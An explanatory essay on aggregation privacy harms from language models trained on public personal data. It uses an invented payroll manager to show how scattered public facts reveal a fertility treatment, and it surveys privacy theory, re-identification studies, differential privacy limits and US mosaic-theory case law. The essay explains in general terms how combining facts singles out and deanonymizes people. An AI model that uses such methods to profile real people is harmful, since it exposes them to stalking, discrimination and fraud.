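# Aggregation harms when language models learn from public personal data

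## What is an aggregation harm, and how could public data cause one?

An aggregation harm is a privacy harm that arises from combining pieces of information and that no single piece would cause. The idea grew out of arguments over government and commercial databases, and it now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on text from the open web, which contains many facts about real people, most of which anybody could already look up. Several privacy laws leave such facts wholly or partly unprotected because they are public. The reasoning is that a person who has already lost control of a fact loses nothing more when someone else reads it. This is sensible for a single fact, but it is less clear that it holds for many facts combined from different places, or for a model trained on all of them.

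Joan Petrie, an invented person, is payroll manager at a printing firm, and the firm's staff page lists her job title and work email address. Her running club publishes race results under members' names and says it meets on Tuesday evenings. A dog rescue charity's site has a photograph of Joan with Biscuit, the greyhound she adopted. On a patients' forum, someone with the username "slowhound" complains that a fertility clinic in the same town misplaced her test results, that she missed her Tuesday run to go back, and that Biscuit was alone in the house all afternoon.

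Anyone can read these four pages without a password. A stranger could learn little from any one of them, but much more from reading them together. The dog's name, the Tuesday run and the town tie "slowhound" to Joan, so the complaint is now linked to her name. The staff page adds her workplace, and a manager who makes the connection learns that Joan is having fertility treatment, which she told strangers because they did not know who she was. A thief gets her email address and a likely answer to a password-recovery question. The link could also be wrong, since Joan's town may have two greyhounds called Biscuit, in which case people would attribute someone else's medical history to her.

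What counts as harm is disputed. *Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2021) separates harm from violation and holds that each can occur without the other. For example, a data broker who compiles Joan's file against the rules but never opens it has committed a violation and perhaps hurt nobody, while a colleague who stumbles on her connection to the forum account may hurt her badly without breaking any rule. Calo divides harms into realizing that one has lost control of personal information and the consequences of that loss. Joan suffers the first when she discovers that the forum account can be linked to her, and the second if her manager passes her over for promotion because of it.

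### The terms, and how a model learns from text

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person (US statutes use the term "personal information"). The information need not be secret. The "slowhound" complaint contains no name, but it is personal data because a reader can work out whose it is.

"Publicly available" is much harder to define. *The Great Scrape* (2025), by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, distinguishes three meanings. The phrase can describe information that many people have seen or could easily reach. It can mean that an authority has designated the information as public, as legislatures do with court and property records. Or it can simply mean "not private", which assumes the point in dispute. Joan's complaint is public in the first sense. No authority has designated it as public, and people disagree about whether she keeps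 a privacy interest in it.

Scraping is the use of programs to visit web pages and copy large amounts of data from them. A site's owner can use a text file named robots.txt to ask these programs to stay away, but the file has no legal or technical force, and Joan does not control it on any of the four sites. Developers filter the scraped pages and combine them with other text to make a training corpus, the collection a model learns from.

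A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Numbers called weights determine its behavior, and a large model has billions of them or more. Training starts with roughly random weights. A program feeds in a passage from the corpus, checks what probability *p* the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty, −ln *p*. Suppose the passage is the charity's caption, "Joan Petrie with her greyhound Biscuit". If the model gave "Biscuit" a probability of 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The program then shifts all the weights very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats the process on other passages, across trillions of tokens. When training ends, the developer keeps the weights and could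 delete the corpus. The weights hold the regularities of language, a great deal of general knowledge, associations between kinds of people and kinds of words, and, for some passages, enough detail to reproduce them, but they don't store the charity's page as a file.

### Three accounts of why combination matters

Solove gave the problem its usual name, aggregation. In the United States, public records follow a person from birth to death and are mostly open by default. *Access and Aggregation* (Solove, 2002) argued that scattered records amount to a "digital biography" once somebody combines them, and that companies were assembling such biographies for purposes far from those of freedom of information laws. Solove blamed what he calls the secrecy paradigm, the idea that nobody can claim privacy in anything that appears in a public record. He sees privacy as an expectation of some limit on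 how accessible information is, so a fact can become less private even if it was never secret.

Solove returned to the idea in a 2006 article that sorts privacy problems into kinds. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the digital rights organization Open Rights Group's guide to that article, quotes his definition of aggregation as "the gathering together of information about a person". Solove considers aggregation a problem because analyzing the combined data can "reveal new facts about a person" that she did not expect anyone to learn when she gave up the pieces. His claim that this is unfair to her depends on the combination revealing something new, since otherwise it would not violate her expectations.

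Solove distinguishes aggregation from identification, which is linking data to a particular person. A database can hold a lot of information about a customer without anyone being able to tell who the customer is, and guards at a checkpoint can identify people they know nothing else about. Joan's case depends on both, because the complaint isn't linked to any particular person until Biscuit's name connects the forum account to her.

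María Angel and Calo have criticized the taxonomy. Solove (2026) replied that a taxonomy is more flexible than a search for privacy's essence, and that the choice of approach often decides whether people get sufficient protection. Joan's case supports his point, since she would have no complaint if the essence of privacy were secrecy. Solove has also written on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy (2024), that the aggregation effect is now undergoing a "vast acceleration", with more data and better algorithms to analyze it.

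In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why theories of privacy offered so little to people who resented the tracking of their public lives. She cited a CD-ROM that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in 1990. It was to contain actual and inferred details of about 120 million people in the United States, including age, marital status, household income and purchasing habits. The companies dropped the product after receiving about 30,000 letters of protest, but they never conceded that it violated anyone's privacy, since it drew only on the public domain and contained nothing they regarded as intimate.

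Nissenbaum's answer is contextual integrity. People have a strong sense of what information belongs in which setting. They readily describe their symptoms to a doctor and their finances to a loan officer, but object when a shop clerk wants their address for a cash purchase. Contextual integrity holds when information moves according to the norms of its setting and is violated when it doesn't, whether or not the information is sensitive. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) made this a general benchmark for privacy. In its developed form, the theory describes any flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. "Slowhound" wrote to fellow patients about a clinic, under a username, to warn them. If Joan's manager receives the same post instead, the flow is different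 because the recipient has changed.

Contextual integrity and aggregation overlap but are distinct. If the forum's owner emailed Joan's real name to her manager, that message would harm her without anyone combining information. Nissenbaum treats aggregation as a further wrong. Combining information almost always moves it out of its setting, and "assemblages are capable of exposing people quite profoundly" in ways that isolated bits are not. She imagines a man going about his day. One person notices that he is tall and blond and wears chinos, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth spots him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each observer learns little, but anyone with all four observations has a portrait of him and can infer things that none of the observers saw.

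Nissenbaum acknowledges a weakness in the theory. If norms only reflect what people are used to, the objection to scraping will lapse once people get used to it. At least some norms must therefore protect something of independent value. She argues that this is autonomy, drawing on the philosopher James Rachels's idea that people set the closeness of each relationship by choosing who knows what about them. This is convincing for the fertility clinic but less so for Joan's race results. Nissenbaum (2007) offers the theory as a framework for evaluating flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy.

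Practical obscurity, a phrase from a US Supreme Court case on criminal records, is the protection public facts have because they are hard to find and combine. Nissenbaum recounts that before computers, anyone who wanted a court or motor vehicle record had to travel to the office, search for it, and copy it out, and this effort protected the records in practice. People also rely on obscurity in everyday life. As Solove and Hartzog observe in *The Great Scrape*, they take out the trash in their pajamas because the odds of anyone seeing them are low.

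Public information can stay obscure because it takes time to find and connect. Suppose it would take six hours to find Joan's four pages and notice the dog. Few people would spend that long looking into a payroll manager. If it took one minute, a former partner, a recruiter or a bored colleague might do it, even though the pages had not changed. The harm can be far worse than embarrassment. The murderer of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer located her through drivers' records, and Congress later restricted the sale of such records.

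People may reasonably ask why anyone should be entitled to have their public records stay hard to find. The best answer is that officials decided to publish the records when they were harder to get. Advocates of limits on drivers' records argued that openness had quite different implications when officials opened those records. Agreeing to publish records that people must visit a courthouse to see doesn't imply agreeing to make them available without effort.

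### Three routes to harm and four points of combination

A language model could contribute to an aggregation harm in three ways. *Memorization* means that a model retains particular training content that somebody can later recover from it. *Inference*, or attribute inference, means deducing an unstated trait, such as age, home city or health, from other information. *Profiling* means combining facts and inferences about one person into a single picture. It often depends on deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account such as "slowhound" to a real person.

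*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) draws similar distinctions based on whether the model acts as a data store, an inference engine or a search engine. In an example similar to Joan's, ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web at length for a user, found the name of a person's pet cat in a comment in a page's HTML, the code behind the visible text.

A model that reproduces a single memorized caption about a dog has repeated a public fact. If that causes harm, the harm is a leak rather than an aggregation harm. It is an aggregation harm when the model supplies several facts from separate sources, or the single fact that connects other facts.

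The combining itself can happen at four points.

| Point | What comes together | In Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Pages from unrelated sites, in one developer's collection | All four pages sit in the same files, with nothing yet to connect them |
| Weights | Whatever training has retained from those pages | A user types Joan's name and the model returns her employer and her dog |
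| Prompt | Text that a user supplies, and the model's general knowledge | A user pastes in the "slowhound" posts and asks for the writer's age and town |
| Agent searching the web | Pages that the system fetches during the task | A user asks for everything about Joan Petrie and receives a file |

These distinctions matter for any remedy. If the developer deleted every page about Joan before training, the corpus and the weights would hold nothing on her. But the user who pastes in her posts could still infer almost as much about her, because the model needs only general knowledge of how people write and what their words tend to indicate. The agent would still find the live pages. We need evidence to judge how much blame belongs to training and how much to what users do with a trained model.

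### The objection that public facts have nothing left to lose

The opposing intuition is that nobody can expose again what is already public. Nissenbaum, who rejects it, calls it the "knock-down" argument. In her example, if you walk downtown in a red sweater, you have shown it to everyone there. You cannot ask them to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, and a law that made them do so would restrict their freedom over something trivial. The philosopher William Parent went further and held that information already documented in a public place "cannot without glaring paradox be called private". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, has similarly described web scraping as automated browsing, which records only what a human visitor could record by hand.

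*Databuse*, an essay from the Washington think tank Brookings, adds that people disclose most of this scattered data knowingly, often in return for some benefit and often on the understanding that somebody will mine it. Building a privacy interest out of such dealings takes, in the essay's phrase, "a feat of intellectual jujitsu". *Untangling Privacy*, a law article from the University of Cambridge, sharpens the objection by distinguishing a loss of privacy, which depends on what others have come to know, from a violation, which depends on how they came to know it. Joan's manager now knows about her treatment, so she has lost privacy. But he learned of it by reading four open pages and thinking about them, and it is hard to say at which step he wronged her.

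The argument from waiver depends on Joan having released the facts herself, but her employer, her club and the charity published three of the four, and she wrote the fourth under a username. This is common, since schools, employers and journalists post much of what is on the web about people. Even when someone has exposed a fact herself, Nissenbaum finds that the argument equivocates about what she agreed to. A shopper accepts that others in the store will see a pregnancy test in her basket, but that does not mean she accepts a company recording the purchase, selling the record, and modeling her behavior from it.

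In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog answer the comparison with browsing by pointing to scale. They argue that automated collection is so cheap that its risk differs from that of browsing in kind, not just in size. This reply is the more contestable one because it depends on how much combining data reveals, which has to be measured.

The remaining argument concerns other people's freedom. Any rule strict enough to stop a manager from compiling Joan's file will also stop someone else from comparing and repeating what is in plain view. Nissenbaum accepts that a society cannot oblige passers-by to look away, and proposes distinguishing between exposing something and giving up control of it, as patent and copyright law already do for inventions and books. The parallel is limited because Joan wants to control facts, which copyright does not cover. Solove and Hartzog are hostile to scraping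 but reject an outright ban, since search engines, researchers and journalists depend on it.

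## How much do harmless facts reveal when they are combined?

For simple facts, we can use arithmetic to estimate reasonably well how much a combination reveals. We can calculate how many people fit a set of facts, to see whether it singles out one person. We can also calculate how much a set of clues should change a guess about something a person never disclosed.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures how much a fact reveals about someone by the share of people it rules out. A fact that holds for a share *p* of people carries −log₂ *p* bits, so one that holds for half the population carries one bit and one that holds for a quarter carries two. Singling out one person among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, which is about 28.3 bits for the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

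A person's sex supplies 1 bit of information. A 76-year span contains 27,740 possible birth dates, so a birth date supplies about 14.8 bits. The Census Bureau's tables cover about 33,000 ZIP code areas, and if each had the same number of residents, a ZIP code would supply 15 bits. Together the three facts would total 30.8 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to single out one person in the United States. Few people would consider any of these facts secret.

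The sum is too high, though, because ZIP codes vary widely in population. The mathematician John D. Cook calculated from actual populations that a ZIP code carries 13.8 bits on average, which brings the total down to 29.6. Some ZIP codes reveal much more than others. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), 90210 in Beverly Hills had 21,733 residents in 2007 and a ZIP code in Louisville, Kentucky, had 452, so living in the Louisville ZIP code revealed 5.6 more bits.

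Bits also add up only when the facts are independent. In the EFF's example, a star sign gives 3.6 bits to someone who knows nothing else, 1.6 bits to someone who knows that the person was born in December, and none to someone who already knows the birthday. Cook notes in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that sex and age also overlap slightly, because women live longer.

The best-known estimate from real data comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), which used 1990 census tables to estimate that sex, birth date and ZIP code together were likely to single out 87% of the US population. Sweeney also bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name and address along with those three facts. Hospital records that states released without names often contained the same three, so anyone could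 join the two files and put names to diagnoses.

Six years later Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, put the figure at 61% using the 1990 census and 63% using the 2000 census. He lacked details of Sweeney's method and could not explain the gap, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of it. She split each ZIP area into age groups and calculated the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex in each group (4,380 for people aged 19 to 24). If a group had no more members than combinations, she counted all of them as unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But some people in a group share a combination by chance. In a group of 4,000 people aged 19 to 24, only about 40% would have a combination to themselves, but her rule counts all 4,000 as unique.

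Golle started from the number of men and women of each age in each area, and assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* people in an area share a sex and a year of birth, the chance that none of the others shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. The typical American under 50 belongs to such a group of about 200, which gives a 58% chance. Golle's figure is safer to use, but the 87% is still repeated, for example in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language models that match unstructured posts to people.

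Golle's results also show how much depends on detail.

| Facts known, in addition to sex | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% unique | 0.0% unique |
| Year and month of birth | 4.2% unique | 0.2% unique |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% unique | 14.8% unique |

The same arithmetic applies to Joan. Suppose her town has 50,000 residents, so that 15.6 bits are enough to single one out. If one resident in 250 runs with the club on Tuesdays and one in 500 owns a greyhound, those two facts together provide 17 bits. On average, 0.4 other residents would still fit both by chance, which is too many to name anyone with confidence. If one greyhound in 200 is named Biscuit, the dog's name, which Joan had the least reason to hide, adds 7.6 bits and reduces the expected number of other matches to 0.002.

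### Film ratings and phone records

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find their own records, partly because it had released only a sample. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Their program took a few facts that an acquaintance might know about a subscriber's viewing and scored every record by how well it fitted them. It gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and declared a match only when the best record scored well above the second best.

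Narayanan and Shmatikov relied mostly on simulation. They picked a record, gave their program some of its ratings with errors mixed in, and checked whether it found the record again. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Finding one subscriber among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, and for the remaining 32% of records, the program needed only about 3 more bits after the two ratings. They add that multiplying the information from one film by the number of films does not give the total, because the films' audiences overlap.

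They then compared the Netflix file with the ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. Two users matched. Their best candidates in the Netflix file scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best, while for nearly all the other users the gap was 2 or less. One match revealed a user's whole viewing history, and they guessed at his politics and faith from his ratings of political and religious films. This was a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny (IMDb's terms restrict automated copying) and they could not confirm the two identities. The 99% figure is also limited, because it is based on clues taken from the Netflix records themselves, which are cleaner than what people post elsewhere.

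Movements are just as distinctive. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of location records from 1.5 million phone users, as Live Science's *Think You're Anonymous?* reported. They measured unicity, the share of people whose record is the only one that contains a given number of points drawn at random from it. Four points, each an approximate place and time, were enough to single out 95% of people.

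Critics replied that a dataset of this size exaggerates the risk, because in a larger crowd more people would share the same four points. One estimate put unicity, the share of people who can be singled out, at about 1% for some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. The critics' method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. The researchers' own model estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. That model rests on assumptions about how people move. Without it, they could prove only a lower bound of 22%, rising to 87% with a fifth point.

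Even after singling out a trace, someone can name its owner only if they also have a few of its points with a name attached, such as tagged photographs or check-ins, and know or guess that the person is in the data. In Joan's case, the charity's caption supplies the name.

### Guessing what nobody disclosed

Suppose Joan had never written the forum post. Her club's race results show that she has missed several races, its photographs show her drinking water at the annual dinner, and the firm's staff page lists her as away on several mornings. Suppose also that 1% of women like her are having fertility treatment, and that each clue turns up for 50% of those in treatment and 10% of the rest.

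Bayes' rule combines the clues by multiplying the odds before any evidence, here 1 to 99, by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The ratio is the clue's probability if the trait is present divided by its probability if the trait is absent, and here it is 5 for each clue. One clue raises the odds to 5 to 99, or a probability of 4.8%. Two clues raise them to 25 to 99, or 20%, and all three raise them to 125 to 99, or 56%. Each clue alone leaves it about 95% likely that Joan is not in treatment, but all three together make it more likely than not that she is. A colleague who concluded that she is would still be wrong 44% of the time, and the gossip would hurt her whether or not he was right.

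The multiplication works only if the clues are independent within each group, among women in treatment and among women who are not. Real clues seldom are. A bad knee would explain both the missed races and the morning appointments. Suppose that among women not in treatment, 40% of those who miss races also have morning appointments, instead of 10%. Once the colleague knows about the races, the appointments have a likelihood ratio of only 50/40, or 1.25. The odds become 31 to 99, and the probability that she is in treatment is 24%. If all three clues came from a single cause, the second and third would add nothing and the probability would stay at 4.8%. Dependence can also make the combined evidence stronger, when clues that rarely occur together in healthy people often do so in patients. Someone who counts clues without knowing how they are related can therefore be very sure of a badly wrong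 estimate.

### A mathematical limit on what training reveals

The colleague used facts about Joan and general knowledge about how often such clues accompany treatment. A language model can learn both from its training corpus. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a model can learn from any one unit of data.

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains the idea with two worlds, one in which an analysis uses your data and one in which the same analysis goes ahead without it. The guarantee is that the results would look nearly the same. Formally, let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run, and let *D* and *D′* be datasets that differ in one unit. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

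Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε makes the two worlds harder to tell apart, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails. Leaving δ aside, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule can be at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular text was in the corpus, evidence from the trained model can then justify raising that to at most 6.9%.

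The guarantee weakens each time the same data is used. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states the basic composition rule, under which *t* procedures that each satisfy ε-differential privacy on the same data together satisfy only *t*ε-differential privacy. A developer who trained five models on Joan's post, each at ε = 2, could promise her only ε = 10 for all five. With sharper formulas, the total grows more slowly over many steps, but it still grows.

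The guarantee weakens in the same way when one person accounts for several units. Removing Joan's *k* texts one at a time turns a corpus that contains them into one that contains none. Each removal multiplies the bound by e^ε, so the bound for the whole comparison is e^(*k*ε). This property, called group privacy, gives *k* units together a guarantee of *k*ε. The δ terms also add up, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((*k*−1)ε)).

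Google's VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters, illustrates the problem. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start. The training program caps how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise to the combined update. The developers' report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document can span several sequences, and several short ones can share a sequence. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the report counts repeated sequences as separate units. The next table applies group privacy to that guarantee.

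| Sequences about one person | Guarantee for the group (ε) | Ceiling on the likelihood ratio | Highest justified belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 4 | 8 | 2,981 | 97% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 99.99% |

Joan's four pages, each in its own sequence, would therefore have almost no protection as a group. By thirteen sequences the accumulated δ exceeds 1, and any procedure satisfies the inequality. These are worst-case limits, and an actual attacker may learn far less. The developers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked its output for the next 50. They detected no memorization, exact or approximate, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. That test detects only copied passages, but a model can retain facts about a person without retaining any passage.

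The obvious fix is to protect everything one person contributed, not just each item separately. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) distinguishes this user-level protection from protection for a single item, because the latter may still expose patterns across a whole conversation. Some theoretical results do not yet cover user-level protection. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) proves its results for single strings and leaves the case of users with many strings to group privacy or new arguments.

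Even user-level protection would not fit Joan's case well. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the user perhaps the most meaningful unit of protection for text, but user-level protection requires a record of which user each example belongs to, and it cannot stop a secret from leaking when many users repeat it. Scraped pages seldom come with such a record. The "user" is also whoever contributed the text, and other people wrote three of Joan's four pages. To guarantee protection for the person a text is *about*, the developer would first have to find every page about her, which is the same aggregation the guarantee is meant to prevent.

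Stronger protection would probably also reduce accuracy. VaultGemma already performs only about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, against 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without the privacy guarantee. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that VaultGemma was also less accurate in longer answers, with an average factual score on science topics of 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. This is expected because a limit that stops a model from learning a secret found on one page also stops it from learning a useful fact found on one page.

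### Facts about everyone, applied to one person

Differential privacy does not try to prevent the colleague's inference. In Dwork's (2011) standard illustration, a study shows that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They go up whether or not she took part, so the finding harmed her, not her participation. She also gains from the finding, because it persuades her to join a program to quit. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) defends leaving such cases out of the definition, on the ground that any accurate study would have had the same effect.

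*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper about the 2020 US census, counts an unwanted inference about someone as a privacy breach only if including that person's own data caused it. This rule makes statistics possible, since a method that blocked every inference about individuals would also block learning anything about the population. But it also allows many inferences that people would resent. Facebook likes correlate with sexual orientation, political affiliation and religion, and the 2020 *Guidelines* use them as an example of what differential privacy does not stop. A company could learn those correlations from consenting users and apply them to someone who took no part.

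*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) supports the objection with an attack. The attacker builds a model of a whole population under differential privacy, and the model predicts individuals' private attributes quite accurately, even though removing any one person's data would barely change it. The paper accepts that this is consistent with differential privacy's guarantee, but argues that learning hidden patterns in a population can still compromise its members' privacy.

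Joan is in the same position as Mary. The likelihood ratio of 5 came from data about other women, so even a perfect privacy guarantee for all of Joan's own data would not stop her colleague from raising their estimate from 1% to 56%.

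## When have US courts treated a collection of public facts as private?

Under the mosaic theory, a collection of facts can deserve legal protection even if each fact alone does not, because harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one. US courts first used the theory to protect government secrets. More than thirty years later, a federal appeals court used it to limit what police may collect about a citizen.

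### State secrets and rap sheets

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's suspected interception of their international messages. The government would not say whether the agency had intercepted anything, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let it stay silent. The judges wrote that gathering intelligence was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, because analysts can fit together thousands of innocuous-looking pieces. Even confirming or denying that the agency had intercepted one protester's messages might help a foreign government work out which channels it was monitoring.

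The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask who had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA research program on mind control. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because a well-informed reader might use an institution's name to identify a researcher. Outsiders can hardly test a claim like this, because they can't show that one piece of information is harmless without seeing the other pieces, which the agency holds.

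*Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989) applied similar reasoning to a private citizen. A CBS journalist and a press group asked the FBI for the rap sheets of four members of the Medico family, whose company had alleged links to organized crime. A rap sheet is the FBI's summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences, compiled from reports by police forces around the country. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after the men had died, but refused to release the fourth, Charles Medico's. The journalists argued that he had little privacy to lose, since the events on a rap sheet had mostly been public when they happened.

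The Court ruled for the FBI without dissent. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The term "practical obscurity" comes from this case. The Act exempts law enforcement records whose release could be expected to invade someone's privacy without good reason, and the Court held that a private citizen's rap sheet normally falls under this exemption.

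No other Supreme Court ruling says as directly that a compilation of public facts can be private. But the Court was interpreting the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress could amend and which covers only what federal agencies release. The journalists also lost partly because the Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and Medico's record would have shown little about that. They could still compile the record themselves by visiting every courthouse in Pennsylvania.

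### Two rules that left public facts unprotected

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. For much of the Amendment's history, courts asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967), when it held that FBI agents had conducted a search by recording a man's calls from outside a telephone booth. Under the test that later courts took from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, officers conduct a search when they intrude on a *reasonable expectation of privacy*, meaning one that the person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. The Amendment restrains only the government, so whether this reasoning applies to private developers is a separate question, and European judges have dealt with bulk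 public data under different rules.

The Court then limited the test through the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they hand to someone else. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied this to checks and deposit slips at a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the numbers a telephone subscriber dials. In each case the Court reasoned that the customer had taken the risk that the company would tell the police.

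The other limit concerns what people do in plain view. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform they expected a suspected drug maker to buy, then followed the car that carried it into Wisconsin. They lost sight of the car, but the beeper led them to a cabin. The Court held that tracking the car with the beeper was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows anyone watching where he is going. The defendant objected that this reasoning would let police watch any citizen around the clock. The Court replied that "dragnet type law enforcement practices" might call for different principles if they ever occurred.

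Both rules follow Solove's secrecy paradigm, and neither considers how much anyone could learn from all the facts together.

### From one trip to a month of trips

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), police had attached a GPS tracker to the Jeep of Antoine Jones, a Washington nightclub owner suspected of dealing cocaine, and recorded its movements for 28 days. The court that had decided *Halkin* held that this was a search, although any passer-by could have seen any one of the trips. The judges said that the chance of a stranger seeing all of them was effectively nil, and held that the whole reveals more than its parts. A visit to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but if she visits a baby supply store a few weeks later, the two visits together suggest that she is pregnant. Someone with a record of a man's movements over a month can deduce whether he goes to church every week,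 drinks heavily or is cheating on his wife.

This is an aggregation harm in the strict sense. To describe it, the judges borrowed the mosaic theory from *Sims*, where it had been used to keep government information from citizens, and used it to limit what the government could learn about citizens.

The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that attaching the device was a physical intrusion on Jones's property. The mosaic theory appeared only in separate opinions, which five justices wrote or joined. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, accepted brief tracking on public streets but thought that long-term tracking was a search in most investigations, and that four weeks was surely long enough to count as one. His reason was essentially practical obscurity, since following a car for a month before computers would have taken a large team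 of officers, and people could safely assume that nobody was doing it. Justice Sotomayor thought that even short-term tracking could reveal a great deal. She suggested asking whether people expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that exposes their political and religious beliefs and sexual habits, and she questioned whether the third-party doctrine suited the digital age.

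In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy "in the whole of their physical movements". Police investigating a string of store robberies had obtained, without a warrant, phone company records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained 12,898 location points, an average of 101 a day. Each point placed him only within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, so a single point revealed almost nothing about him. The Court held that the police had conducted a search by obtaining the records.

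The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine, although Carpenter's phone company had the records. The majority said that a detailed record of someone's movements differs in kind from a bank slip, and that phone users do not really choose to share it. The Court called its decision narrow. It held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, left open whether obtaining fewer would be, and said that it was not questioning the use of ordinary security cameras.

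*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) extended the reasoning to a whole city. Planes photographed about 90% of Baltimore for some twelve hours a day, and a contractor kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared as a blurred dot, but police could identify someone by following the dot to a front door or matching it with other police data. A closely divided federal appeals court held that using the images to track people's movements was a search. The judges agreed that people expect security cameras to film them on city streets, but objected to a record that let police retrace movements across the city over the previous 45 days.

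### Kerr's objections

Law professor Orin Kerr criticized the theory in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Judges had always examined an investigation one step at a time, deciding whether each act, such as opening a bag, was a search. Under the mosaic theory, steps that are not searches individually can together become one, so someone has to decide when that happens. If 28 days of tracking is a search, an officer on the tenth day needs to know whether she is already conducting one. Justice Scalia had raised the same problem in *Jones*, asking about two days of tracking a suspected seller of stolen electronics.

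Kerr's other main question was which investigative steps courts should group together. Police might track a car for a week, obtain phone records for another week, and then watch a house. It is unclear whether these form one mosaic or three separate acts, whether a month's pause restarts the count, and whether one agency must include what another has seen. The remedy is also unclear. If a court finds that surveillance became a search on the fifteenth day, it must decide what to do with the evidence from the first fourteen. Kerr concluded that judges should abandon the theory and let legislatures set the limits.

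Alito had already partly answered this in *Jones* by noting that police who are unsure can ask for a warrant. That helps an officer on the tenth day of tracking someone, but not a judge ruling on a case where nobody asked for one. The majority in *Carpenter* used seven days, which Justice Kennedy's dissent called arbitrary. The studies of phone records suggest he was right, since a handful of data points can single out most people and the seventh day makes no particular difference. If courts need a cutoff, it should probably be much earlier.

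In 2013, the law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron proposed that the police should need legal authority to use any surveillance technology capable of broad and indiscriminate monitoring, however little they collect in a particular case. Their test answers both of Kerr's questions, since there is nothing to add up. But it also covers short uses that reveal almost nothing.

### Two hours of location data

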